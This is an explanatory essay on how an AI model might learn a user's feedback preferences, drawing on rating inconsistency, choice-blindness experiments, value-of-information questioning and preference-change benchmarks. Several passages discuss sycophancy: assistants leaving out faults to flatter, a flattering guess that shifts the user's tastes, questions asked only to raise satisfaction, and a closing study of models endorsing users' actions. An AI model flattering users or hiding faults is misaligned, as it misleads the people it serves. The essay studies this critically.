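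They also tested the effect of wording, using a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests meant the same thing, 16.7% of rating pairs differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a rewording of it. The less consistent half of the raters also gave harm ratings about 13 points lower on average. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency isn't just random noise that averages out. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, which may explain part of this pattern.

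Random answers can't be predicted from a person's earlier ones, which may be one reason modeling individual tastes added so little on such datasets. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that richer statistical models could describe much of the inconsistency, but argue that the types need different remedies. A developer might discard non-attitudes, fix the task that produced the artifacts, and keep constructed preferences while noting the conditions under which people expressed them.

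### Choices swapped in secret

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested whether people notice when someone reverses their choice. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of replies and explained some of their choices. For four of the pairs, the page that asked for an explanation showed the reply they had rejected, labelled as the one they had selected. In 91% of the 200 swaps, participants explained the choice without objecting. One participant chose an account of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then after the swap praised the other reply as specific and accurate, although it wrongly described Lucifer as a planet.

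The 91% probably overstates how often people failed to notice. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the written explanation explicitly mentioned it. Across the whole experiment, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, and nine who had objected to none of the swaps described them in a questionnaire afterwards. Some explanations also fitted the reply the person had originally chosen. Participants saw only one reply when they wrote their explanations, so they had to rely on memory, and some may have assumed they had clicked the wrong button.

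People in the experiment readily explained choices they hadn't made, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence of a firm preference. The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were random, though, because a person can have a preference and still forget which of two unfamiliar texts she picked. Ana would probably be more likely to notice a swap between critiques of her own story, but Wu did not test anything so personal.

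Wu also reversed some of the human choices used to train reward models. Reversing 10% of them at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer might not notice. Reversing the 30% in which the two replies had the closest scores did far more damage than reversing the 30% with the clearest winners. This is a harsher test than unreliable answers would be, because it reversed every choice in the selected group. But people's answers are also least stable when the two replies are close.

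### Ten reactions from one evening

Suppose that Ana does have a lasting preference for blunt or warm critiques. Each of her reactions can then be split into three parts:

reaction = lasting part + occasion part + noise

The lasting part is the same every day. The occasion part, which includes things like mood and haste, is shared by all her reactions in one session but changes between sessions. The noise is different for every reaction. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this model from psychology, in which the parts are called trait, state and error.

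Let σ² be the combined variance of the occasion part and the noise, and let ρ be the share of it that comes from the occasion part. Then ρ is also the correlation between two of Ana's reactions in the same session, once we set aside her lasting preference. Averaging n reactions from one session shrinks the noise but leaves the occasion part as it was, so the variance of the average is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

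The average of n independent reactions would have a variance of σ²/n. Comparing the two shows that n reactions from one session are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The following values are for ρ = 0.5:

| Reactions | Worth in independent reactions |
|---|---|
| 2 in one session | 1.3 |
| 10 in one session | 1.8 |
| Any number in one session | Less than 2 |
| 1 in each of 2 sessions | 2 |
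| 2 in each of 5 sessions | 6.7 |

Two picks a week apart therefore reveal more about Ana's lasting preference than ten picks in one evening.

In the earlier example with Bayes' rule, Ana's two warm picks raised the probability that she prefers warmth from 30% to 76%. That calculation treated the picks as independent. If they came from one evening and ρ is 0.5, they count as about 1.3 independent picks, and the probability rises only to about 62%. If she had made ten warm picks that evening, a system that treated them as independent would calculate a probability above 99.9%, when it should be about 73%.

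These figures are rough because the formula is exact for averages but not for choices between two options. A direct calculation gives a similar limit. Suppose that writers who usually want bluntness have a bad evening one time in five, and on those evenings choose just as writers who want warmth do. Then however many warm critiques Ana picks in one evening, those picks are at most five times as likely if she has a lasting preference for warmth as if she usually wants bluntness. They can raise the probability that her preference for warmth is lasting from 30% to at most 68%. A second evening of equally one-sided picks could raise it to 91% if her mood that evening were unrelated to her mood on the first.

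### How much of behaviour is passing?

None of these studies measured ρ for reactions to critiques. Harry and colleagues estimated something related using Reddit posts. They took three posts from each of 1,667 users, all from different forums, and had a language model score every post on 26 psychological scales, such as extraversion and attitudes to risk. Lasting differences between people accounted for only 26% to 28% of the variation, and differences between posts by the same person accounted for the rest.

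That remainder includes scoring errors as well as real changes in the person. Harry and colleagues argue that error can't explain it, partly because the results were similar for all 26 scales and for two scoring methods. But the two methods' scores on the same scale had an average correlation of only 0.06, which suggests that the errors were large. The scales also measured personality as it appears in writing, not preferences between replies. So we can't use the study to determine how much Ana's taste in critiques depends on her mood.

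In sociology, Kiley (2021) used repeated surveys of the same Americans to test whether people whose answers change later return to a settled baseline or keep their new answers. In an earlier article, Kiley and Stephen Vaisey examined 183 survey questions and found that most changes looked like short-term shifts or measurement error. If the same is true of people's preferences about an assistant's replies, the assistant should treat an unusual reaction one evening as temporary until it appears again.

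### Moods that return

Some changes in what a person wants are predictable. If Ana wants gentleness whenever a magazine has rejected her work, she doesn't have a stable preference for gentleness in general, but she may have one for gentleness after a rejection. Averaging over all her evenings would miss that pattern.

Harry and Feng (2026) argue in *Personas Are Not People* that no fixed profile, however detailed, can capture how a particular person responds to a particular situation. They give the example of a resident who ignores a text message from the city about a flood but leaves at once when a neighbour knocks. A profile that records "distrusts authorities" would predict that no warning will work, and one that omits this would predict that any warning will. Their proof depends on two assumptions, and a profile could in principle record the conditions under which a preference applies.

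One proposal is that a system should first work out which of a person's identities a situation brings out, such as parent or employee, and then predict what that person will do. In tests on existing data, a system built this way came closer than fixed profiles to matching how much real people's behaviour varies between situations. But none of the systems tested could predict much about how a particular person would respond, so it remains unclear whether the approach would help with someone like Ana.

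A simpler step is to store the circumstances with each memory. Ana's profile could record "picked the warmer of two critiques twice on 3 March, after a rejection" instead of "prefers encouraging feedback". The assistant could then judge whether the entry applies to her next request. *PairPref* (2026) tests models on this judgment with 1,227 pairs of situations. Two human annotators agreed 99.25% of the time about whether a remembered preference applied in a revised set of 400 situations. Researchers wrote these situations for the test, so real cases may be less clear.

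Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* preferred replies written without the model's memories more often than replies that used them. Under ordinary instructions, they preferred replies without memories 41.9% of the time and replies with them 38.7%. When the model had instructions to use memories as much as possible, the figures were 49.3% and 34.6%. The researchers had selected pairs of replies in which the memories made a large difference, so these results may not hold for ordinary requests.

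### Two speeds of learning

A system can keep one estimate of what a user wants in the current session and another of what she wants in general. Suppose that positive scores mean liking warmth, that the average user scores 0, and that each score is the sum of a lasting preference, an effect of the occasion and noise in the individual reaction, each with a variance of 1. If Ana's ten reactions one evening average +2, the best estimate is that 0.95 comes from her lasting preference, 0.95 from the occasion and 0.1 from noise. The system should expect a score of 1.9 for the rest of that evening, but only 0.95 the next week. If ten reactions the next week average −1, the estimate of her lasting preference falls to about 0.3. The assistant can therefore be warm to Ana on the first evening without concluding that she always wants warmth.

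In 2009 Yehuda Koren used a similar idea to predict film ratings on Netflix. His model gave each user a lasting average, a gradual drift, and a separate adjustment for each day the user rated films. The adjustment helped explain the other ratings from that day and kept them from distorting the lasting average.

Another common method gives old evidence less weight, but the faster the weight falls, the less evidence the system has to average. Suppose Ana has one session a week. If each session's weight halves every week, the estimate never rests on more than the equivalent of three equally weighted sessions, so one bad evening can move it a lot. If the weight halves every four weeks, the estimate can rest on the equivalent of about 12 sessions. But if Ana's preference really changes, half the weight will still be on her old preference four weeks later, compared with about 6% under the faster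 rate. Koren found that his predictions were best when old ratings lost no weight, even though users' tastes did change.

Asking again on another day, or with different wording, separates lasting preferences from passing moods more directly. If each answer has an 80% chance of being right and the errors are independent, the majority of three answers is right 90% of the time and the majority of five 94%. Amatriain and colleagues found that having people re-rate films could improve recommendations. Repetition won't help where Ana has no preference, though widely varying answers would suggest that she has none. It also won't reveal a consistent misunderstanding, such as Ana always taking "helpful" to mean "encouraging", because her answers will still agree with each other.

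The way a person compares two replies may also help identify weak preferences. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) found that annotators who went back and forth between the replies at least twice disagreed more with other annotators. But people can disagree with others while being quite sure of their own preference.

### Tests on changing preferences

A system must also notice when a lasting preference changes. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on invented users, each with about six months of conversations. In one example, a restaurant owner likes to be comforted with stories, but after a series of major events she prefers step-by-step plans. She mentions the events without saying that her preference has changed. The model must pick the reply that suits her now from five options, one of which fits her old preference.

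The best of the 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time, and the average was 26.3%, compared with 20% for guessing. The researchers made the test hard by keeping only questions that five models got wrong without the history. If errors had been spread evenly across the wrong options, 25% of them would have matched the old preference. The average was 29.2%, and every model was above 25%. But nearly all of the excess came from histories written by OpenAI's o3, where the figure was 38.2%. For histories written by two other models, it was 25.7% and 24.6%. The 25 models were also only 2.7 percentage points less accurate on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, so most of their difficulty did not come from relying on old preferences.

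A smaller experiment gives better evidence of a failure to update. Li and colleagues gave two newer models only the conversations relevant to each of 200 questions. GPT-6 Astra answered 27% correctly and Gemini 4 Argon 58%, no better than with the full history. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the change raised these scores by 22 and 11 points, respectively. This suggests that the models often failed to infer the change from the conversations alone.

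Searching the history didn't help either. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw only the ten messages ranked highest by a keyword search, its accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2%. The search found the conversation about the life event for only 18.5% of the questions, slightly less often than a random selection would have. Someone who describes a fire at her restaurant doesn't mention how she likes to be comforted, so her words don't match those in a question about comforting her.

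According to Li and colleagues, models were also less accurate on changing preferences than on fixed ones in the 2025 test PersonaMem-v2, and the 2026 test Memora penalizes models that rely on outdated memories. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) tests whether a system can learn the style preferences of 60 simulated users over 60 sessions each.

HorizonBench can't test reading (d), because its users' preferences change only with life events, not with passing moods. A test of reading (d) would include a user whose preference changed for one bad evening and then returned to normal, and would mark the model wrong if it kept writing gentle critiques afterward.

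Li and colleagues followed 160 real people for 13 weeks to decide how often life events should change preferences in the test. Participants described an event they expected in the next two weeks and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated them again at the next survey. After 17.5% of the events that took place, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement was probably ordinary inconsistency. Events that participants had cancelled or delayed could have shown how much ratings move without the event, but Li and colleagues left them out.

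Even if the 17.5% figure is accurate, most events did not bring a change of that kind. But 59% of the questions in HorizonBench concern preferences that have changed, so a model trained to do well on it might learn to assume that people's tastes have changed whenever something important happens to them. If Ana tells her assistant that a magazine has accepted her story, the assistant has a reason to check whether she still wants gentle critiques, but only weak evidence that she doesn't.

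## Asking, or acting on a guess

An assistant that is unsure how to write Ana's next critique can ask her or guess. A question takes her time, and a wrong guess gives her a critique that doesn't suit her. To compare the two, decision theorists calculate how much better the assistant would do, on average, if it had her answer before writing.

### The value of a question

Suppose for now that Ana either wants faults named gently, as in reading (a), or wants encouragement and will still endorse that wish later, as in reading (c). The assistant considers these equally likely, so any critique it writes has a 50% chance of being the right kind. It could instead show her the two equally warm critiques mentioned earlier, only one of which names faults, and ask which she prefers. If her answer matches her real preference 80% of the time, about the rate that people's repeated choices suggested, following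 it raises the assistant's chance of being right from 50% to 80%.

In general,

value of a question = Σ P(answer) × V(after that answer) − V(now)

where V is the expected worth of the best action given what the assistant believes at that point, and the sum runs over the possible answers. If the right critique is worth 1 to Ana and the wrong one 0, the question is worth 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. The assistant should ask if that exceeds the cost of asking. The idea dates from the 1960s, and Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply it to language models that act for a user.

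A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the assistant does. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that Ana wants the faults listed. If it asks and she picks the critique without them, its confidence falls only to 69%, so it will list the faults whatever she answers. The stakes matter too, since the same doubt may justify a question about a diagnosis but not about a birthday poem. An assistant that asks whenever its confidence drops below a fixed level would treat the two alike.

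*From Questions to Decisions* (2026) tests whether AI agents that make plans for people ask only for the few facts that would change their decisions. Each person knows facts missing from the request and the records. The test values each hidden fact by the regret that could result from not knowing it, and includes controls for facts that leave the plan unchanged.

### Adaptive elicitation

In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (2000), Chajewska, Koller and Parr used the value of information to choose questions about prenatal tests for conditions such as Down's syndrome. The tests raise the risk of miscarriage, so the best choice depends on how a woman feels about each possible outcome. Doctors often assumed everybody had the same values, and so recommended testing to all women over 35. But asking each woman about all 108 outcomes in the model would take hours.

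Their method starts with a prior learned from other women's values and then repeats four steps:

1. Find the best course of action given current beliefs about this woman's values.
2. Estimate how much she would lose, on average, by following it instead of the course that is truly best for her.
3. If that expected loss is below a set threshold, stop and recommend the course.
4. Otherwise, ask the question with the highest value, update the beliefs and start again.

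Each question is a standard gamble. The woman chooses between a certain outcome and a gamble that gives the best possible outcome with probability s and the worst otherwise. If she prefers the certain outcome, it is worth more than s to her, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0 and the best is 1.

A conventional interview varies s until the woman can't decide, but her answers are least reliable there. Chajewska and colleagues proved that, if her values for different outcomes are independent, the most useful s to ask about is one where two courses of action tie, because her answer there best helps to choose between them. That s is usually some way from her point of indifference (0.21 on average over 20 questions), so the question is fairly easy for her to answer. Ana's assistant likewise needs to know only whether she values encouragement enough to justify leaving the faults out of the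 critique, not exactly how much she enjoys it.

The researchers tested the method on values that 51 pregnant women had given in an earlier study. With the looser of two thresholds, it needed 2.3 to 3.9 questions on average, depending on the mother's age, and the average loss was 0.01 to 0.04. The stricter threshold took 5.9 to 9.0 questions and cut the loss to between 0.001 and 0.015. Some losses were much larger than average, reaching 0.28 under the looser threshold.

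These tests took the recorded values as the truth. Chajewska and colleagues acknowledge that people find such questions hard, often answer inconsistently, and give very different values when asked in different ways. A short interview is less tiring but leaves fewer chances to notice a mistaken answer.

### Planning several questions ahead

After Ana's first answer, the assistant has an 80% chance of acting correctly. It could ask her about another pair of critiques. If the errors in her answers are independent, the second answer will agree with the first 68% of the time, which raises the chance to 94%. The other 32% of the time, the answers cancel out and the chance falls back to 50%. The average is 0.68 × 0.94 + 0.32 × 0.5 = 0.80, so a second question alone doesn't improve the assistant's average chance of being right. Asking a third and going by the majority of the three answers would raise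 it to about 90%.

Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, identified this weakness in valuing questions one at a time. If no single answer can change the decision, the assistant stops asking, even if several answers together would change it. He instead treats the whole interview as one problem. (A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a model of a series of decisions by someone who can't see the true state of affairs, which here is the user's preferences.) Apart from a discount on later rewards, the value of holding certain beliefs is the larger of two quantities:

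- the expected worth of the best action now
- the average value of the beliefs after the best available question, less the cost of asking it

The second quantity includes the value of any later questions, so a question can be worth asking because of the questions that could follow it. Ana's assistant could ask a second question, then a third only if the first two answers disagree. This takes 1.32 extra questions on average and raises the chance of acting correctly by nearly 10 percentage points. It is worthwhile if the burden of each question on Ana is less than about 0.07.

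Boutilier's model also allows for wrong answers and gives each question its own penalty. The model is hard to compute, because a person's values can vary continuously and the assistant would have to plan for every belief it might form about them. He therefore works out an approximate plan in advance, so that the assistant can respond quickly during the interview.

### Separating Ana's readings

Ana's choice between two equally warm critiques separates (a) from the other two readings, but it can't separate (b), in which she enjoys praise that she will later regret, from (c). Under both (b) and (c), she would pick the critique that leaves out the faults, but under (b), as under (a), the assistant should still tell her about them. To separate (b) from (c), the assistant needs her later opinion. After a week, it could tell her that the critique left out some problems and ask whether she would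 rather have heard about them.

Suppose the assistant starts with the probabilities from an earlier example, 50% for (a), 20% for (b) and 30% for (c). Her choice and her later verdict are each 80% reliable, with independent errors.

| What the assistant has learned | (a) | (b) | (c) | Best critique | Chance it is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 30% | Gentle, with faults | 70% |
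| She picked the critique with faults | 80% | 8% | 12% | Gentle, with faults | 88% |
| She picked the one without | 20% | 32% | 48% | Gentle, with faults | 52% |
| She picked the one without, and later wished she had heard the faults | 31% | 50% | 19% | Gentle, with faults | 81% |
| She picked the one without, and was still glad a week later | 8% | 13% | 79% | Encouragement | 79% |

Her choice alone doesn't change what the assistant should do, which is to list the faults gently whichever critique she picks. The verdict alone would raise the chance of acting rightly from 70% to 80%, and the two together raise it to 84%. If she picks the critique that lists faults, no verdict would change the decision, so the assistant has to follow up only about half the time.

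Ana may have been having a bad day, as in reading (d), so the assistant should also repeat the choice on another day. The later verdict is a problem too, because to give it Ana must learn that the critique left something out, and under reading (c) that may be what she wanted to avoid.

### When there is no prior to trust

These percentages are invented, and a real assistant may have no good source for its own. In *Incremental Utility Elicitation with the Minimax Regret Decision Criterion*, Wang and Boutilier describe a method that chooses an action without a prior. The system keeps a list of the preferences that the person's answers haven't ruled out. For each action, it finds the largest possible regret under any of those preferences, then picks the action whose largest regret is smallest.

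Suppose Ana might want either the faults or encouragement, and the assistant has three critiques to choose from:

| Critique | Worth if she wants the faults | Worth if she wants encouragement | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full list of faults | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Praise only | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Praise and the most serious fault | 7 | 6 | 4 |

The rule selects the third critique, which is at most 4 points worse than the best one. If a loss of 4 points is tolerable, the assistant can send that critique without asking anything. If not, it asks questions until the largest regret is small enough.

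Wang and Boutilier compared three ways of choosing those questions. The first picks the question whose less useful answer would help most. It can stall, because often every question has some answer that wouldn't help. The second averages the improvement over both answers, but it can get stuck on a question whose answer is already certain. The third weights each answer by its probability, though the choice of action still doesn't use probabilities. It did considerably better than the other two in their experiments.

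Minimax regret can be too cautious because it gives an unlikely preference as much influence as a likely one. If the assistant had good reason to be 90% sure that Ana wants the faults, the full list would be worth 9 on average and the compromise only 6.9. The method also treats each answer as certain, so one careless reply can rule out what she wants. It suits a first conversation with a user the system knows very little about, when a bad mistake would matter more than a mediocre result.

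### Language models that ask

These methods choose from questions with a fixed form, whereas a language model can write its own. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, gave GPT-4 five minutes to question each user, using either yes-or-no questions, open questions, or borderline examples to judge. Other users wrote a paragraph about their preferences or labelled existing examples. The study had 388 participants and covered which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. GPT-4 then predicted each person's judgments on new cases.

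The model's questions led to better predictions than people's own descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons, or 7 of 10 when the measure also rewarded learning quickly. Yes-or-no questions did better in every domain, though the difference wasn't statistically significant in the one about bread. People found answering questions no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding. Questions can also bring up distinctions people wouldn't think to mention, such as whether someone who likes articles about tennis follows the professional tour or wants to improve their own serve.

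GPT-4 had instructions to ask informative questions but didn't calculate how useful an answer would be. Dong and colleagues added that calculation. Their system has a model estimate how likely each possible intention is, simulate the user's answers to several questions, and ask the best question only if its value outweighs the burden of answering it. They tested it with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, diagnosis, flights and shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But the researchers chose the number for that burden themselves, so the tests don't measure how much real users mind being asked. The system also looks only one question ahead, so it has the weakness that Boutilier described.

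*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) describes training a small model, Qwen3-8B, to ask better questions and then testing it on people. The researchers removed details from long descriptions of photographs and rewarded the model for recovering them from a simulated user. With one question per missing detail, the trained model recovered 78% of the details, compared with 28% before training. It did no better than the original model when it couldn't ask anything, so the improvement came from asking better questions rather than guessing better.

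In the human study, 76 people completed 456 rounds. In each, they tried to get the assistant to recreate a picture, and they could stop answering questions whenever they liked.

| Average per round | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.90 | 2.81 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in similarity to the target picture | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

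The trained model got better results from fewer questions, but people read and wrote more words, so the number of questions is a poor measure of effort. The researchers did not measure how tiring people found the task. It was easier than Ana's in one important way, because participants could look at the target picture throughout, while Ana may not know what critique she wants until she has read it.

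Disagreement among language models can be a simpler sign that a question is needed. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) sends the same request to several models and groups their answers by meaning. If the answers fall into different groups, the request is probably ambiguous, and the best question is the one whose answer would bring the models closest to agreement. *CLAIM* uses this procedure to create training data, so the finished system needs only one model. The procedure can miss a needed question if every model wrongly assumes that Ana wants bluntness, or produce an unnecessary one if the models disagree about something she doesn't care about. *CLAIM* partly addresses this by having another model judge whether the request itself lacks essential information.

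*Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to ask general questions before specific ones. The researchers take a full profile of someone's taste in films, remove facts one by one starting with the most specific, and teach the model to ask the question that would restore the fact just removed, so it learns to ask about genres before directors. This order makes for a natural conversation, but the model is trained to complete the profile, and many facts in a profile would never change a recommendation. Another limitation is that the evaluation used simulated users.

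Vague words are another problem. An "original" essay might have new ideas, an unusual style or an odd structure. Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026), in *Let Me Clarify*, call such descriptions soft and measure softness by how many different valid interpretations they allow. In a preliminary study, people broadly agreed about which descriptions were softer, and clarification changed their judgments systematically. The researchers' system asks questions until a description is specific enough, then turns it into a short program that the user can inspect and correct. The word "encouraging" in Ana's profile is also soft, because it could mean gentle wording, praise for what works, or silence about what doesn't.

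### Asking when there is no need

A model can recognize that something is uncertain and still be wrong to ask about it. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, set out three rules:

- Act if some action is acceptable under every preference the person might have.
- Ask if every possible preference can be satisfied, but no single action satisfies them all.
- Propose relaxing a requirement if no action meets the requirements as they stand.

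Suppose a group hasn't said whether it cares more about price or light in an apartment. If one apartment is best either way, the assistant should choose it. If no apartment meets both the budget and the commute limit, knowing more about the group's tastes won't help, and the assistant should suggest changing one of the limits.

The researchers tested four models on 4,320 problems with known solutions. GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time, and in 303 of its 321 errors it intervened when it could have just acted. The same was true of 468 of Claude 5 Sonnet's 551 errors. Both models usually recognized when they did need to intervene.

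Part of this came from how the researchers asked for the answer. On a second set of problems, they looked at matched pairs where only one problem required intervention. GPT-6 Astra got both right in 77% of pairs under the original instructions, and in 98% when the instructions spelled out what each kind of response had to contain. The problems were also logic puzzles that listed every possible preference. With a real user, the assistant would first have to work out the possibilities.

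### What a question costs

In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found little sign that asking questions burdens people, but they did find a different drawback. They had 180 people use an assistant for three everyday decisions each, such as renting an apartment or buying a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. Two of the three replies each person received broke a stated requirement. For example, a reply might suggest a lock that someone could install themselves, as they wanted, but that would arrive in two weeks when they needed it installed within one.

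| Result | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent reviewing the reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Feeling that the assistant understood them (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

Only 17% of those who answered questions agreed that answering took extra effort. They had some reason to accept more replies, because the replies now matched their preferences, but acceptance rose by about as much for faulty replies as for correct ones. People accepted 60% of faulty replies when the fault concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it didn't. They may have felt that the assistant had already dealt with that topic. The study can't separate the effect of being asked from the effect of getting replies that fitted their answers.

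One drawback of asking a question is therefore that people do less checking afterwards. If the assistant asks Ana whether she wants the faults named and she says yes, she may assume that the critique names all of them. Satisfaction ratings won't reveal this drawback, because satisfaction went up. If developers reward an assistant for satisfaction, it may learn to ask questions that make people feel understood, whether or not it needs the answers.

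### Wording and self-image

The wording of a question can also affect the answer. Chajewska and colleagues cite evidence that people often construct preferences as they answer, and research in which the order of the gambles changed the values people ended up with. Li, Tamkin and colleagues looked for a related effect by comparing the later judgments of people GPT-4 had questioned with those of people who had written their own descriptions, and found no shift. That is mildly reassuring, but each group had only 20 to 30 people on each topic, so the study could have missed a small effect or opposite effects on different people.

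The assistant can reduce the problem by showing Ana examples of feedback instead of describing it. She could easily say yes to both "Do you want honest feedback?" and "Would you like some encouragement?" Two unlabeled critiques, shown in random order, give her less of a hint about which answer would reflect well on her.

Examples also help answer the objection that people describe who they would like to be rather than who they are. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied 1,396 people in PRISM who had said how important seven qualities were to them before rating 29,347 replies. On average, they rated the importance of both factual accuracy and helpfulness at about 89 out of 100. Answers that nearly everyone gives are of little use for inferring one person's preferences.

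People who gave a quality higher priority tended to prefer replies from models that other participants considered strong on it. But their priorities didn't predict how they reacted to the measurable text features the researchers used to represent those qualities. Specific requests were more informative. People who asked for shorter answers, even in an earlier conversation, gave less credit for length when rating replies, and people who asked for longer ones gave more. An assistant would therefore learn more by asking Ana whether to list every fault than by asking how much she values honesty.

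The ratings in PRISM are only approval signals, though, so a mismatch with what people say doesn't show that what they say is wrong.

### When a default beats a question

Guessing is often better when the user can easily correct a mistake. Suppose answering a question would take Ana 0.05 units of effort and settle what she wants. If the assistant guesses instead, it is wrong 30% of the time, and correcting a mistake takes her 0.1 units. Guessing therefore takes her 0.03 units on average, so the assistant should guess. Guessing is a good way to choose a reply's length or layout, since she can see at once if the guess was wrong.

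A question is more worthwhile if the assistant will use the answer often. If asking reduces the benefit by 0.05, a question that would improve one critique by 0.01 isn't worth asking, but it becomes worthwhile if the answer will improve each of the next 20 critiques by that amount. This favours asking early about preferences that are likely to last and guessing about details of a single request.

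A default is reversible only if the user finds out it was wrong. If the assistant leaves out the faults without saying so, Ana may never know there was anything to correct. Listing them all is also hard to undo if it makes her stop writing.

The assistant could instead write warmly about what works, say plainly that it has left out some problems with the ending, and offer to list them. Under (c), this tells her a little more than she wanted to know. Under (a), she can ask for the list straight away. Under (b), she may turn down the offer that evening but ask for the list a week later, which would give the assistant the later verdict it needs.

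## When the guess changes the person

So far, Ana has wanted the same thing, and the assistant has only had to find out what. But the assistant uses its guess to choose which critiques she reads. Those choices limit what it can learn from her reactions, and over time they may change what she likes.

### No evidence about what she never saw

Suppose Ana would give a thumbs-up to 85% of frank critiques and 70% of warm ones. An assistant without this information writes one critique of each kind, then keeps writing whichever kind has the higher approval rate so far. The chance that she dislikes the first frank critique and likes the first warm one is about 10% (15% × 70%). If that happens, the approval rate is zero for frank critiques and will always be above zero for warm ones, so the assistant will write only warm critiques from then on. After a thousand of them, it will have a precise estimate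 of how often she approves of warm critiques, but still only one reaction to a frank one.

So about one user in ten with Ana's tastes would keep getting warm critiques through bad luck. An assistant that started out confident that users like flattery might never try a frank one.

If the assistant overestimates how much she wants frank critiques, it tends to correct the mistake, because it writes more of them and sees how she reacts. But if it underestimates this, it stops writing them and learns nothing more about whether she wants them.

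The remedy is to sometimes try an option that currently looks worse, which engineers call exploration. If the assistant picked one critique in ten at random to be frank, it would have about ten reactions to frankness after a hundred critiques. A user who really dislikes frankness would get about ten unwelcome critiques. Offering a choice between two replies is gentler, but the assistant learns nothing about frankness if both replies are warm.

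Exploring late also tests something different from exploring early. If Ana gets her first frank critique after fifty warm ones, she may take it badly because the warm ones led her to expect praise. Her reaction would show how she feels about frankness now, which may differ from how she would have felt at the start.

### A guess that makes itself true

In the earlier model of value plus flattery, an assistant leaves out faults once flattery sways the user by more than 0.6. Suppose flattery sways Ana by 0.5, but the assistant guesses 0.8 and flatters her. If each flattering critique raises the true figure by 0.02, it reaches 0.62 after six critiques, and the assistant would now leave out faults even if its estimate were perfectly accurate. If the assistant had guessed 0.5, it would have listed the faults, the true figure would have stayed at 0.5, and Ana's reactions would have supported that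 guess instead.

The numbers above are invented, but experiments on choice blindness, the failure to notice that someone has swapped one's choice, show that a false record of a choice can change later preferences. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2013), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked 40 people which of two faces they found more attractive. For some pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most a third of the swaps.

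Participants later chose between the same pairs again. They picked the same face as before 93.3% of the time if there had been no swap, but only 56.6% of the time after a swap, or 43.8% if they hadn't noticed it. The 43.8% may partly reflect weak preferences, since people with no strong favourite are probably less likely to notice a swap. But the swaps were random, so weak preferences can't explain the overall drop. At the end, participants also rated each face separately, and they rated a rejected face higher if a swap had made it look like their choice.

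All of this happened in one session. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such changes last. In the first experiment, 140 people rated their agreement with political statements on a tablet, which secretly moved two of each person's answers to the opposite side of the scale. Participants accepted about half of the altered answers as their own. When they rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later, 73% of the accepted answers were on the opposite side from the original. A week later, 41% were still on the opposite side, compared with 12% of the answers the tablet had not changed.

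People had felt less sure about the accepted answers, so that comparison exaggerates the effect. Across all the altered answers, including those people had corrected, the average shift towards the false answer was about 13 points on a 100-point scale after a few minutes and 5 points after a week. The effect was larger when people had given reasons for the false answer. A second experiment with 232 people confirmed these results, though Strandberg and colleagues cite another group's study of faces in which the effect had disappeared after a week.

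An assistant could have a similar effect by accident. It might tell Ana, "Since you prefer encouraging feedback, I'll focus on the strengths", when she had only picked two warm critiques on a bad day. If she accepts this description, she may come to fit it, especially if the assistant asks her why she likes encouragement. These experiments didn't test user profiles, but they are a reason to show Ana what she chose and when, rather than a general statement about her taste.

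### What agreement does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined how an AI model's agreement affects people's judgment of their own behaviour. They first compared 11 models with human advisers on 3,027 requests for personal advice, measuring how often replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The human advice came from newspaper-style advice columnists and popular Reddit comments.

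The paper reports that the models did this "49% more often than humans", but the figure is a difference in percentage points. In an earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), humans responding to the advice requests endorsed the user's action 39% of the time, and the models did so 77% to 94% of the time, or 87% on average. The models' average is 48 points above the human rate and more than twice as high.

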